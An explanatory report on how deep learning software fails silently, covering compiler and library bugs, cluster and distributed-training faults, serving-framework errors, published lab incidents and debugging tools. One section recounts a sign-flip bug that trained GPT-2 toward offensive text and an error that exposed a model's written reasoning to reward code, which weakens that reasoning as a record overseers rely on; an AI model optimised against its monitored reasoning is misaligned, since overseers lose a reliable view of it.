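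Li and colleagues then ran five existing compiler-testing tools on 77 of the bugs. Together the tools found 26, but none of the 15 graph bugs. Some of these bugs need several runs to appear, but the tools usually compare a model's output before and after compilation only once. Most of the others involve parts of PyTorch that the tools rarely include in their test models, such as operations that change settings instead of calculating numbers. Li and colleagues also wrote a tool that uses a language model to alter existing tests based on past bugs, and it found 23 new bugs in the compiler. PyTorch's developers have confirmed all of them and marked 14 as high priority.

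### Why comparing a CPU with a GPU misses most silent bugs

A tester who doesn't know the right answer to a calculation can run it on both a CPU and a GPU and compare the results. Suppose the right answer is y, the CPU's result is wrong by a, and the GPU's is wrong by b. The test measures

|(y + a) − (y + b)| = |a − b|

A test that compares the results from two devices detects an error that only one of them has. If both have the same error, the difference is zero and the test passes, however large the error is.

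Identical errors are common because devices share much of a framework's code. CPUs and GPUs have separate routines for arithmetic, but a mistake in how a function interprets its arguments or sets its defaults usually affects both. Comparing numbers also won't reveal a bug that produces a misleading message or changes a setting.

In the study of silent library bugs mentioned in the first section, Zhang and colleagues used a tool named TransFuzz to find 31 new ones in PyTorch 2.6 and 2.7. Comparing CPU with GPU results could have revealed only one of them, in a function for sparse tensors, which are mostly zeros. Seven produced misleading messages. Another made a function give the wrong answer when checking whether an Intel GPU supports a certain number format. Twenty-three of the 31 had been in PyTorch for more than three years.

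TransFuzz uses a language model to extract from each past bug report the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug and a way of recognising it. The tool then looks for functions that do similar work, and the language model writes a test for each, with a definition of a wrong result that has to suit that function. For example, PyTorch once had a bug in which compiled multiplication gave different answers for a × b and b × a. The same check would raise a false alarm for the function that calculates remainders, because dividing 7 by 3 leaves 1 and dividing 3 by 7 leaves 3. TransFuzz therefore uses a language model again to review each suspected bug and reject false alarms.

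The result of 30 in 31 is good evidence that many silent bugs remain after years of comparing CPU and GPU outputs, but it does not establish what share of all silent bugs these comparisons miss. Earlier tools had already made such comparisons, so PyTorch's developers may have fixed many of the bugs that this method can find. TransFuzz also looks for bugs that resemble old ones, and Zhang and colleagues count a bug separately for each function it affects, so one type of mistake can contribute several of the 31.

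### Failures on a shared cluster

Companies usually train large models on clusters that many developers share, which adds more ways for training jobs to fail. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Program Failures of Deep Learning Jobs*, collected 4,960 failures over three weeks at Microsoft, which are the source of the Microsoft figures in the previous section. They sorted the error messages into 20 categories and examined 400 failures closely to find their causes.

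Some of these programs ran for a long time before they failed, wasting GPU time. According to *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), failed jobs used more than a third of all GPU time on Philly, the Microsoft platform where these programs ran. The share was 9.3 percent on the clusters of SenseTime, a Chinese company. These figures cover failures of every kind, including ordinary coding mistakes.

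In a second Microsoft study, *An Empirical Study on Quality Issues of Deep Learning Platform*, Gao, Shi and colleagues examined problems that users had reported to the team running a training platform. They took a random sample of 360 issues from November 2021 to February 2022 and traced each to its cause.

| Source of the problem | Issues | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 102 (28.33%) | 57 faults in whole machines, 25 in networks, 20 in GPUs |
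| Platform | 102 (28.33%) | 37 system defects, 21 overloaded resources, 14 cases of maintenance |
| Users | 156 (43.34%) | 54 code bugs, 42 broken platform rules, 35 missing permissions |

Whether a fault belongs to the user or the platform is partly a matter of judgement. In one case, a machine ran out of main memory when a user tried to load an entire dataset into it. Gao and colleagues count this as a platform fault because the platform set no limit on memory use. Counting all 21 cases of overload as user faults would raise the users' share to 49 percent and lower the platform's to 23 percent. The sample is also a poor guide to how often users' code fails, because people who recognise their own mistake have no reason to report it to the platform team.

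Only 14 of the issues came from incompatible software, perhaps because the platform supplies ready-made environments with matching versions. One job still got stuck because the standard environment had an older version of CUDA than the developer's own computer.

More than half of the 360 issues were crashes, but some issues were easy to miss. One user found that three of the four GPUs assigned to a job had been idle since it started, even though the job appeared to be running normally.

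Hardware faults can stop a job that has no bugs, and they matter more as jobs get larger. One of the jobs used 56 GPUs and failed after a long run because one GPU had an uncorrectable memory error. If each GPU had a 0.1 percent chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 56 would fail that day would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁶, or about 5.4 percent. In 125 of the 360 cases, resubmitting the job was enough to get it going, usually because it then ran on different machines.

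## What goes wrong when large language models are trained and served?

A large language model can have any of the bugs described so far, and building one involves steps that a digit classifier doesn't need. Developers spread one training job over many GPUs and store numbers at low precision to save memory. They also change the model's design often and convert its weights between formats several times before customers use it. Each of these steps requires programs written by different people to match exactly, and the loss often falls as usual even when they don't.

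### One model on many GPUs

BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, was trained for three and a half months on 384 GPUs, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, the weights fill 352 gigabytes, more than four of those GPUs can hold. Training takes several times as much memory because the program also stores gradients and the optimizer's running averages.

Developers divide the work in three main ways and often combine them. In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and processes different examples. In pipeline parallelism, different GPUs hold different layers. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs each hold a slice of the same array of weights. The GPUs then have to combine their partial results, often with an operation called all-reduce, which adds one number from each GPU and gives every GPU the total.

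Suppose eight GPUs each hold one part of a gradient, and every part is 0.5. After an all-reduce sums them, each GPU has the correct total, 4. If the developer forgets the all-reduce, each GPU keeps 0.5. If the program performs it twice, it adds eight copies of 4 and gets 32. The gradient has the right shape in all three cases, so the program doesn't crash.

Special frameworks organise this exchange. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) examined 308 resolved bugs in three of them: 168 in Microsoft's DeepSpeed, 131 in Colossal-AI and 9 in Nvidia's Megatron-LM. The most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect results and failed builds. Hangs were the rarest symptom and occurred only in training.

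The leading causes were API misuse, incorrect implementation, configuration errors and missing checks of a precondition, all of which also occur in frameworks for a single GPU. One configuration error set the amount of data that machines exchange at a time to 12T instead of 12 megabytes, about a million times too much, which slowed the program down. Four other causes exist only because the work is distributed:

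| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Allocation | DeepSpeed put new tensors on the current GPU, but its developers had overlooked two functions, whose tensors went to the CPU |
| Communication | A machine in a Colossal-AI job failed without telling the main one, so the display still showed it "running normally" |
| Distributed tensors | Megatron-LM assumed that a tensor occupied one continuous block of memory, which was no longer true after a transfer between GPUs |
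| Concurrency | One Colossal-AI process emptied a store of gradients that other processes might still be using |

Forty-eight percent of the fixes changed ten lines or fewer, but a fifth changed more than 50. The longest fix that Yu and colleagues describe took nearly five months and changed 1,775 lines, because Colossal-AI's basic tensor type did not support operations that overwrite data in place.

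Only nine of the bugs come from Megatron-LM, so the study is mainly about two other frameworks. It also includes only bugs that were reported and fixed, and distributed bugs can take a lot of hardware even to reproduce. One appeared only when a user trained a large model on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs with 1,024 gigabytes of main memory. Another user tried to reproduce it on a smaller machine, but the program got stuck for an hour without showing the error.

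*Understanding LLM-Centric Challenges for Deep Learning Frameworks* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws on accounts from 11 users and eight framework developers of their work with language models. Both groups often encountered distributed training failures, memory shortages and numerical errors. Users also complained about unclear settings and how little they could observe during training, while developers focused on lower-level matters such as making operations run on different hardware.

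### A wrong average and a lost update

Two small errors of arithmetic show how a long training run can go wrong without any visible sign.

The first is in the loss. When a batch is too big for a GPU's memory, the program splits it into micro-batches, processes them in turn and combines the results. Suppose one micro-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2. Averaging the two means gives

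(4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

but the average over all 100 tokens is

(10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

The Keras bug in the previous section involved the same averaging error but affected only the displayed figure. Here the program calculates its gradients from the wrong average. Each token in the short micro-batch has a weight of 1/20 and each token in the long one 1/180, when all of them should have 1/100, so the model learns nine times as much from a token in the short micro-batch as from one in the long one. The loss still falls because the model is improving on a slightly different mixture of text from the one its developers chose.

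The other error comes from rounding. Many programs store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of sizes but keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If the optimizer adds 0.000005 to a weight there, the result rounds back to the weight's old value. Ten thousand such updates, which should add 0.05 in total, leave the weight unchanged.

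The usual remedy is to have the optimizer update a more precise 32-bit copy of every weight, where the small steps add up. After 13 steps the weight in that copy has moved by 0.000065, more than half the gap, so the bf16 version rounds to the next value. The copy takes extra memory, and a developer who is short of memory may choose a setting that omits it.

Rounding also makes other bugs harder to find, because it makes the result depend on the order of the calculation. In bf16, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice to 256 gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first gives 258. GPUs that share a sum add its parts in a different order from a single GPU, so a correct distributed program and a correct single-GPU program will give slightly different results. A tester has to decide how large a difference indicates a bug.

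In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to set that limit. They run a trusted single-GPU version of the model twice, the second time with random changes to the input about the size of a rounding error, and measure how much those changes grow through the layers. They then run the distributed program for one step and compare its intermediate tensors with the single-GPU version's. In their plots of two bugs, harmless differences stayed close to the size of one rounding error, while the errors from the bugs were around 100 times that size.

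TTrace detected all 11 known silent bugs that its developers reproduced from Megatron-LM and a related Nvidia library, and three new ones that Nvidia has confirmed. Two of the known bugs scaled the loss incorrectly. Another selected the wrong entries from the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, but only when the program split the table between GPUs. A developer watching the loss would have waited 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, for it to differ by 3 percent from that of a correct run, while TTrace took 54 seconds. However, TTrace needs a trusted version of the model that fits on one GPU.

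### 61 problems in five new models

The most detailed recent evidence on training comes from *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that checks a newly released model before Amazon's teams commit to a long training run. In September and October 2026, the researchers applied it to five models in three frameworks, AutoModel, Megatron-SWIFT and Miles. They covered 13 combinations of model and framework, because OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ran only on Miles. An AI coding agent chose and ran the checks, and a human reviewer approved its plans and confirmed each problem.

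They found 61 problems, of which 32 were silent, and sorted them into seven patterns:

| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or loss masks differed from the official release | 12 | 11 |
| Layers broke when split between GPUs, packed with several documents or run with another kernel | 14 | 6 |
| Training failed at certain text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Optimizer updates were lost or misapplied | 7 | 4 |
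| A resumed run differed from the saved one | 5 | 5 |
| Conversion altered the model | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 |

Problems with tokens arise before any training. A program turns each conversation into tokens using a chat template, a set of markers that shows where each speaker's turn begins and ends. A loss mask then selects the tokens the model should learn to produce. For GLM-5.3-Flash, the mask left out the token that ends a reply, so the model was not trained on when to stop. It learned the rest of each conversation normally, so the loss still fell.

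In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, some weights in the attention layers received eight times their correct gradient when the developer split the layers between eight GPUs. The framework added up the parts of the gradient twice, as in the all-reduce example above. The fault barely showed in the loss because it affected only those weights.

Long training texts can cause more obvious failures, such as running out of memory. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a component that scores each token against every block of the text, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the text's length. On data whose longest text had 67,877 tokens, the training run ran out of memory at the second step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash trained successfully on texts of a few hundred tokens but ran out of memory on texts of up to 4,914 tokens. Wen and colleagues reproduced this eight-machine failure on one machine in about three minutes, which ruled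 out communication between machines as the cause.

One of the optimizer problems is a real case of the rounding error. The weights were stored in bf16 with no 32-bit copy, and the learning rate was 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that a step should have changed, 92 percent kept their old value. An update as large as that learning rate changes only weights smaller than about 0.002, where bf16 values are closer together. Training looked normal because some weights still changed.

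Long training runs often stop and restart, so the training program periodically saves its state. When a run of GLM-5.3-Flash restarted, the optimizer's step count was lost, which such optimizers use to scale their running averages. The resumed run's loss differed from an uninterrupted run's by up to 3.7 percent, while repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02 percent, so chance cannot explain the gap. Few developers would have an uninterrupted run to compare with.

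#### The transposed experts

Training frameworks arrange weights differently, so developers convert a model when they load it and again when they export it for use. Anything the conversion program does not recognise, such as a new number format or an extra table, may disappear or end up in the wrong place.

The worst example involved gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers in such a model contain many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The loading program swapped the rows and columns of one matrix in each of a layer's 32 experts. The matrices were square, so their shapes still matched, as with the 10×10 array in an earlier section.

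The run started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token, so a loss of 1.48 corresponds to a typical probability of about 23 percent, and 17.08 to about one in 26 million. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.2, so the damaged model did far worse than chance. Its loss then fell during training, and the run passed the tests for stable training.

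This bug shows that whether a fault is silent depends on what the developer checks. The loss curve had the shape of an excellent run, but anyone who knew that the loss should start near 1.5 would have noticed the problem in the first line of the log.

#### New designs and other people's code

Twenty-eight of the 61 problems appeared in a part specific to the model, such as its variant of attention or its low-precision weights. The cause of 27 was in the framework's dependencies, mostly Megatron-LM or the libraries that adapt new models to it. Their developers release them separately, so the version a framework uses may not support a new model or include a fix that already exists elsewhere.

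These figures are consistent with the idea that new designs and separately developed parts cause many of the problems, but they provide little evidence about older models, because Wen and colleagues tested recent mixture-of-experts models soon after release, when few people had trained them. They also counted the same cause as two problems if it appeared in two frameworks. Forty-two of the 61 problems have now been fixed or reported to the responsible developers, and Amazon's team was the first to raise eight of those.

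### Checking each part against a reference

A falling loss is weak evidence that training is correct, so Plumbline compares each part of training with a result that the code under test did not produce. For conversations, the reference is the official chat template, and every token and label must match exactly. To check loading, Plumbline first fills every weight with "not a number", so any weight that the loader skips keeps that value. To check export, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, which should leave the weights unchanged. The exported weights must therefore be identical to the originals.

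Gradients can't match exactly because of rounding. For these, Plumbline runs one training step with the first few layers of the real model and compares the gradient g with the gradient from the model's official code, which runs on a CPU in 32-bit precision:

relative error = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. A gradient eight times too large has a relative error of 7. Plumbline also measures ordinary noise in two ways, as the difference between two identical runs and as the difference between the official code in bf16 and in 32-bit precision. A group of weights fails if its error is more than four times the larger of these two differences.

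In the runs Wen and colleagues examined, the error reached 3.44 times the noise when there was no known defect, and failures with a known defect started at 4.35 times. The limit of four lies between these values with little room on either side, so a milder defect could go undetected.

The comparisons with references were the first to find 29 of the 32 silent problems. Reading the code while setting up the checks revealed two more, including the transposed experts. Full training runs were the first to find 21 problems, but only one of these was silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed.

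This is strong evidence that a stable run can be wrong, but 29 in 32 is not a detection rate, because the 32 don't include silent problems that every check missed. The order of the work also matters, because some reference checks run before any long training. The full runs were easy to outperform, since Plumbline judged only whether they followed their recipe and stayed stable, not whether the loss had the right value.

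References are also not always available. Hugging Face's Transformers library supplied the reference gradients for the other models but had no implementation of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so that model's layers were not judged. If a framework runs the official code itself, the comparison cannot reveal a bug in that code because both sides share it.

### Wrong answers from the serving software

A well-trained model can still give bad answers if the software that serves it to users has a bug. This software processes many requests at once and uses its own fast routines for attention and other steps, so its developers effectively reimplement each model.

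In *EKKA*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source serving frameworks. They found the errors by searching bug reports for words such as "accuracy", "inconsistent" and "garbage". The most common symptom, at 43.8 percent, was text that looked valid but scored worse on standard tests. Other symptoms were nonsense, endless repetition and different answers to the same input.

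| Where the cause lay | Share |
|---|---|
| The framework's own logic | 30.6% |
| The code or settings for a particular model | 25.5% |
| Kernels, the low-level GPU programs | 24.5% |
| Numerical precision alone | 19.4% |

These percentages cannot be counts out of 70. They fit 98 labels exactly, so some bugs presumably have more than one cause.

A bug in the serving library vLLM reduced the score of Google's Gemma 3 on a test of common sense by nearly 30 percent. Some of the model's layers should attend only to a window of recent tokens, but vLLM applied the window to every layer. The model still wrote fluent English, but when asked for the total cost of a food order, it answered $100, while a correct implementation answered $29. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

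Other cases repeat faults from training. In SGLang, splitting Qwen3.5-4B between two groups of GPUs left the second group without the weights of the model's final layer. In vLLM, a running total in bf16 accumulated rounding errors, because bf16 is so imprecise that 256 + 1 equals 256.

Developers compared the faulty framework with another one in about half of the 70 cases. Gu and colleagues built a tool, Ekka, that automates this comparison. It uses a language model to match the parts of the serving software to those of the Transformers library, which is the reference, and to write code that lines up their outputs. Ekka then divides the serving software's error by the reference's rounding error. This ratio was close to 1 for nearly all correct parts and between 3.13 and about 1,094 for faulty ones. Ekka looks for the first part after which the ratio stays high.

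Ekka was tested on 17 real bugs, and its list of three suspects contained the faulty part in 80 percent of first attempts, at a cost of about $30 per bug. It also traced four unresolved errors to causes that the frameworks' developers confirmed. Gu and colleagues left out bugs that they could not reproduce with reasonable effort, such as those that needed other hardware or particular requests arriving at the same time. A company running a large service is likely to have these bugs.

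### What the laboratories have reported

Companies that serve their own models publish few records of bugs, and what they publish usually follows complaints. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude noticed worse answers. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the company traced the problem to three bugs in its infrastructure. One, a routing error, affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour.

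The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that bugs sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system choose lower-quality responses too often. Because the bugs came and went and overlapped, and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, two users with the same question could have had quite different experiences. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, that it had found the causes.

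Some users had suspected that Anthropic was saving money by weakening the model at busy times. The company denied this in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison quotes: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders cannot check this, but the three bugs would be enough to explain the complaints.

OpenAI had a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that a group of engineers spent a week testing possible explanations and found no single large cause. They found a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose next. It made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, for example from English to Korean, in fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Some older hardware also gave slightly worse results, and the company removed it. The engineers also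 suspected two extra line breaks around the list of tools in each request, but found them harmless.

In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The fault was again in the software around the model, to which The Decoder describes three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, and reversed this on 7 April. On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after an hour. Because of a coding error, the reasoning was deleted at every later turn, which, in the company's words quoted by Willison (2026), "made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive". The last change added restrictions to the model's instructions.

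Only the deletion error is clearly a bug in the sense used here. The reduced reasoning worked as its developers intended, but they misjudged how much users would mind. Users could not tell the two apart because both made the agent seem less intelligent.

Anthropic's tests missed all three problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different versions from customers, that the deletion error appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3 percent drop in quality from the new instructions. Tests also need enough tasks to detect a drop that small. If a model passes 80 percent of 500 tasks, chance makes the difference between two runs vary by about 2.5 percentage points, so a real drop of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing that variation to 1.5 points, half the size of the drop, would take about 1,400 tasks.

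These reports show that serving bugs can noticeably lower a leading model's quality for weeks. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because companies investigate what their users notice and choose what to publish.

### When a bug changes what training rewards

The bugs above make a model worse at its task, but a mistake in the code that calculates rewards can give it a different task. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue texts in ways that people liked. People compared or rated samples, and a second network learned to predict their judgements as a score, r. Training on that score alone can drive a model towards strange text that happens to score well, so the program also subtracted a penalty for text that the original GPT-2 would have been unlikely to write. If k measures that difference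 and β sets the strength of the penalty, training should maximise

r − βk

One night, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would normally produce gibberish, because the reversed formula, −r + βk, rewards text for being unlike GPT-2's. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals cancelled for k, and the program in effect maximised −r − βk. Take three invented samples, with β = 0.5:

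| Text | r | k | Intended: r − βk | All reversed: −r + βk | With the bug: −r − βk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and fluent | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Offensive and fluent | −2 | 2 | −3 | 3 | 1 |
| Gibberish | −1 | 10 | −6 | 6 | −4 |

A different text has the highest value in each of the last three columns. With the bug, the model scored best by writing fluent English that people would hate. The instructions had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced only such text. The team was asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

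Reading a single sample would have revealed this bug, but a chart of the reward might not have, because the program was increasing the number it was set to increase. A program can also calculate its reward correctly and still train the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that, in the same project, people who judged summaries preferred sentences copied whole from the article, so the models learned to copy. The code was correct, and the fault, if it was one, was in the judges' instructions, which asked only for accuracy.

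Reward code can also receive information that its developers meant to withhold. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward code in about 8 percent of training episodes, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The error had also affected two earlier models. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and rewarding or punishing it could make it a less reliable record. Redwood argues that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have exposed the mistake. The arithmetic supports this, since if 8 percent of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random ones include none is about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would have had at most a 1 percent chance of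 catching an earlier error of the same kind, which affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples.

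## Why are these bugs hard to find, and what finds them?

To fix a bug, a developer has to notice that something is wrong, reproduce the problem and find its cause. Deep learning makes all three steps harder, and tools that help with one often do little for the others.

### Nothing exact to check against

A single wrong prediction doesn't prove that a network has a bug. A developer who sees an accuracy of, say, 91 percent has to judge whether the program should have done better.

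Bugs are easier to find with a reference to compare against, such as a published score, an earlier run or a trusted implementation of the kind Plumbline uses. But a new model may not have a reference, and even a correct program rarely reproduces an old score exactly.

### Identical runs, different results

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) trained a 36.5-million-weight image classifier 16 times, using the same data, settings, software and model of GPU. They also fixed the random seeds, the numbers from which a program derives its random choices, so every run began with the same weights. The finished models' accuracy still ranged from 77.3 to 80.2 percent.

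Seeds control the random choices that developers make on purpose, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. The remaining variation came from the software underneath:

- Several processes prepare the data in parallel, and the order in which they finish can change the order of the examples.
- Nvidia's cuDNN library offers several routines for the same operation. The framework times them at the start of a run and keeps the fastest, which may be a different one next time.
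- GPU threads add numbers in an order that varies, which changes the rounding.

Each difference is tiny, but training repeats the calculation thousands of times and every step starts from the result of the last.

The 2.9-point difference is the largest that Pham and colleagues found with fixed seeds. They tested this network with 11 combinations of library versions, and the smallest range was 1.6 points. For a network with only 7,206 weights, the range never exceeded 0.1 points. The test set had only 2,500 images, and a larger one would probably have narrowed the ranges. Results for single categories varied far more. One of the 16 models recognised 8 of the 21 camels in the test set, and another recognised 19.

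Without fixed seeds, a small digit classifier called LeNet5 gave the most misleading results. In 16 runs of the same program, the best accuracy was 99.0 percent, but four runs stayed below 20 percent, and the worst got 8.6 percent, which is worse than random guessing. A developer who ran it once and got 8.6 percent would have looked for a coding mistake that wasn't there.

In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by Pham and colleagues, 83.8 percent did not know or were unsure that software alone could cause variation between identical runs. The team also checked 225 conference papers that trained and evaluated deep learning systems, and only about a fifth had repeated identical runs to measure variation.

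Frameworks now have settings that make many operations give the same result every time, though usually more slowly. These settings are useful for repeating a failure but less useful for comparing two versions of a program, because even a harmless code change can alter the rounding and make training turn out differently, much as a new seed would. The outputs of trained models can vary too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in language models' token probabilities on three Nvidia GPUs and one Huawei chip.

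### What a one-point difference costs

Suppose a developer suspects that a code change has lowered accuracy by one point. If d is the drop and s is the standard deviation between identical runs, the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop. Assuming s is also one point, n is 15.7, so the developer needs about 16 runs each of the old and new versions. Detecting a half-point drop would take about 63 runs of each. Pham and colleagues measured an s of 0.7 for the network with the 2.9-point range, which would reduce the 16 runs to about 8.

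A developer who runs each version only once can easily misjudge which is more accurate. Pham and colleagues compared two networks whose average accuracies were 91.2 and 90.3 percent. The better network's worst run scored 90.4 percent and the other's best run scored 91.4 percent, so an unlucky pair of runs would have made the worse network look better.

Their larger network took around five hours to reach its best state on one GPU, so 32 runs would take almost a week. Finding the cause takes even longer. In ordinary software, a developer who knows that one of the last 64 changes broke something can find it in six tests of a few minutes each, by testing the middle version and ruling out half of the remaining changes each time. If every test needs 16 training runs, and the good version needs 16 as well, the same search takes 112 runs, or about 23 days on one GPU, and each test would still miss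 a real drop one time in five.

Nobody can do this with a model like BLOOM, which took three and a half months to train once. Developers therefore check something quicker to measure than final accuracy, such as whether a single training step changes the weights it should.

### Causes outside the code

An extrinsic bug is caused by something outside the project's own code history, such as a library, a driver or a GPU, so a developer can read every line of the project without finding the cause.

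In *Towards Understanding the Challenges of Bug Localization in Deep Learning Systems*, Jahan, Shah and Rahman (2024) tested how well four automatic tools find the file responsible for a reported bug. They collected 2,365 bugs from deep learning systems and 2,913 from other software, all in Python, and compared 1,795 from each group. The tools rank a project's files by how well they match the text of the bug report. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that the files developers changed to fix the bug are nearer the top of the list.

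| Tool | What it compares | Deep learning | Other software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BugLocator | Words, and similar past reports | 0.314 | 0.459 | −32% |
| BLUiR | Words, with names of classes, methods and variables treated separately | 0.257 | 0.385 | −33% |
| BLIA | The same, plus error traces and the history of changes | 0.355 | 0.539 | −34% |
| DNNLOC | Words, plus links learned by a neural network | 0.408 | 0.595 | −31% |

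All four tools did worse on deep learning bugs, but the size of the gap is doubtful. Jahan and colleagues also report separate scores for frameworks, libraries and tools, the three kinds of project in their deep learning sample. For every tool except BLUiR, the overall score is lower than all three separate scores, which is impossible if they come from the same reports. Averaging the separate scores, weighted by number of reports, would give gaps of 11 to 19 percent. The comparison also left out applications, so its results apply more to bugs in software like PyTorch than to bugs in a team's own training script.

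Two researchers read 385 reports from each group to classify the causes. They judged 40 percent of the deep learning bugs to be extrinsic, compared with 10.65 percent of the others. The share was 82 percent for GPU bugs and 22 percent for training bugs. It was also high, at 48 percent, for bugs in deep learning projects that had nothing to do with deep learning, so the high rate may come from the number of outside components these projects depend on rather than from deep learning itself.

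Whether a bug comes from inside or outside the project is sometimes debatable. One bug classed as extrinsic involved a translation model that ran on a computer's first GPU but not on its second, because the program put the model and the data on different GPUs. That could equally be a mistake in the project's code.

Extrinsic bugs, whose causes lie outside the project's own code, were harder to locate in both deep learning projects and other software. In deep learning projects, DNNLOC scored 0.334 on extrinsic bugs. On bugs from the project's own code, it scored 0.486 for deep learning and 0.505 for other software, which suggests that outside causes explain much of the gap between the two groups. In one GPU bug that came from the project's code, a user assigned four GPUs to a job and three stayed idle. The bug report shared hardly any words with the faulty file, and the four tools ranked that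 file between 43rd and 65th.

### Making the failure happen again

A developer who receives a bug report usually tries to reproduce the failure first. In *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs*, Shah, Rahman and Khomh (2024) tried to reproduce 165 bugs, most of them from Stack Overflow, and succeeded with 148. They cite earlier work in which only 3 percent of the deep learning bugs examined were reproducible.

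Much of the difference probably comes from how much repair work each team was willing to do. Almost none of the 148 bugs appeared when Shah and colleagues ran the posted code unchanged. They had to fill in what the posts left out, and they describe ten kinds of edit, such as generating input data, building the missing network and choosing hyperparameters. In one case, a user got an error when calculating a confusion matrix, a table of which classes a model mixes up. The post left out the data and the line that imported the function. Shah and colleagues invented a small dataset with several classes, added the import and got the same error.

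Invented data reproduces this error because the shape of the data caused it. It would not reproduce a fault in the original data, such as wrong labels. A missing detail can also make a report useless. Another user complained that Keras did not recognise an object of its own type, but the post did not show the imports. The code worked for someone else who tried it, and a commenter suggested that the user had mixed two versions of Keras.

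Shah and colleagues then asked 22 developers to reproduce bugs. Half of them received advice on which details and edits matter for each type of bug. That half reproduced 22.92 percent more bugs than the other half and took 24.35 percent less time. These figures are rough because each group had only 11 people, but it takes little effort to follow the advice, which is to report the versions, imports, hyperparameters and shape of the data along with the code.

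### Watching a training run

Some tools look for signs of bugs in the numbers that training produces. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) presents a Keras tool of the same name that records each layer's outputs, the loss, the gradients and the changes in the weights. The tool stops when it detects a known symptom, such as a value that is not a number, weights whose average never changes, or a loss that starts to rise. It then reports the layer and whether the problem arose while the network was calculating its output or updating its weights.

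In one Stack Overflow example, a classifier barely learned because it had the wrong loss function and lacked activation functions in two layers. Keras's own checks stopped training after 1 to 35 seconds, but reported only the point at which they stopped it. DeepLocalize took 0.14 to 2.14 seconds, depending on how the developer connected it, and identified the weight update in the second layer as the location of the problem. Weight updates are calculated from the loss, so this led back to the loss function.

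Wardat and colleagues tested DeepLocalize on 40 faulty programs. It detected 34 of the faults, only slightly more than the 32 detected by the best of Keras's own checks. But DeepLocalize also located 21 of the faults, while Keras located none.

Two later tools, DeepDiagnosis and DeepFD, build on this idea. DeepDiagnosis recognises more symptoms and suggests a fix, such as a different loss function. DeepFD replaces fixed rules with classifiers. Its developers planted faults in working programs and taught the classifiers which fault produces which pattern, using numbers recorded as the faulty programs trained. When AutoTrainer detects a symptom such as vanishing gradients, it applies standard remedies one at a time, continuing training after each to see whether the symptom disappears.

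### Learning the rules from good runs

A program can break a rule of training without producing a number that looks wrong. TrainCheck, which Jiang and colleagues built after studying 88 silent training errors, works out such rules from programs known to be correct. It records the function calls and variables in their runs, looks for relationships that always hold, and checks whether a new run breaks any of them. For instance, if every correct program resets its gradients before calculating new ones, TrainCheck will flag a program that doesn't. It will also flag a program that accumulates gradients on purpose, so someone has to decide whether the broken rule is a bug.

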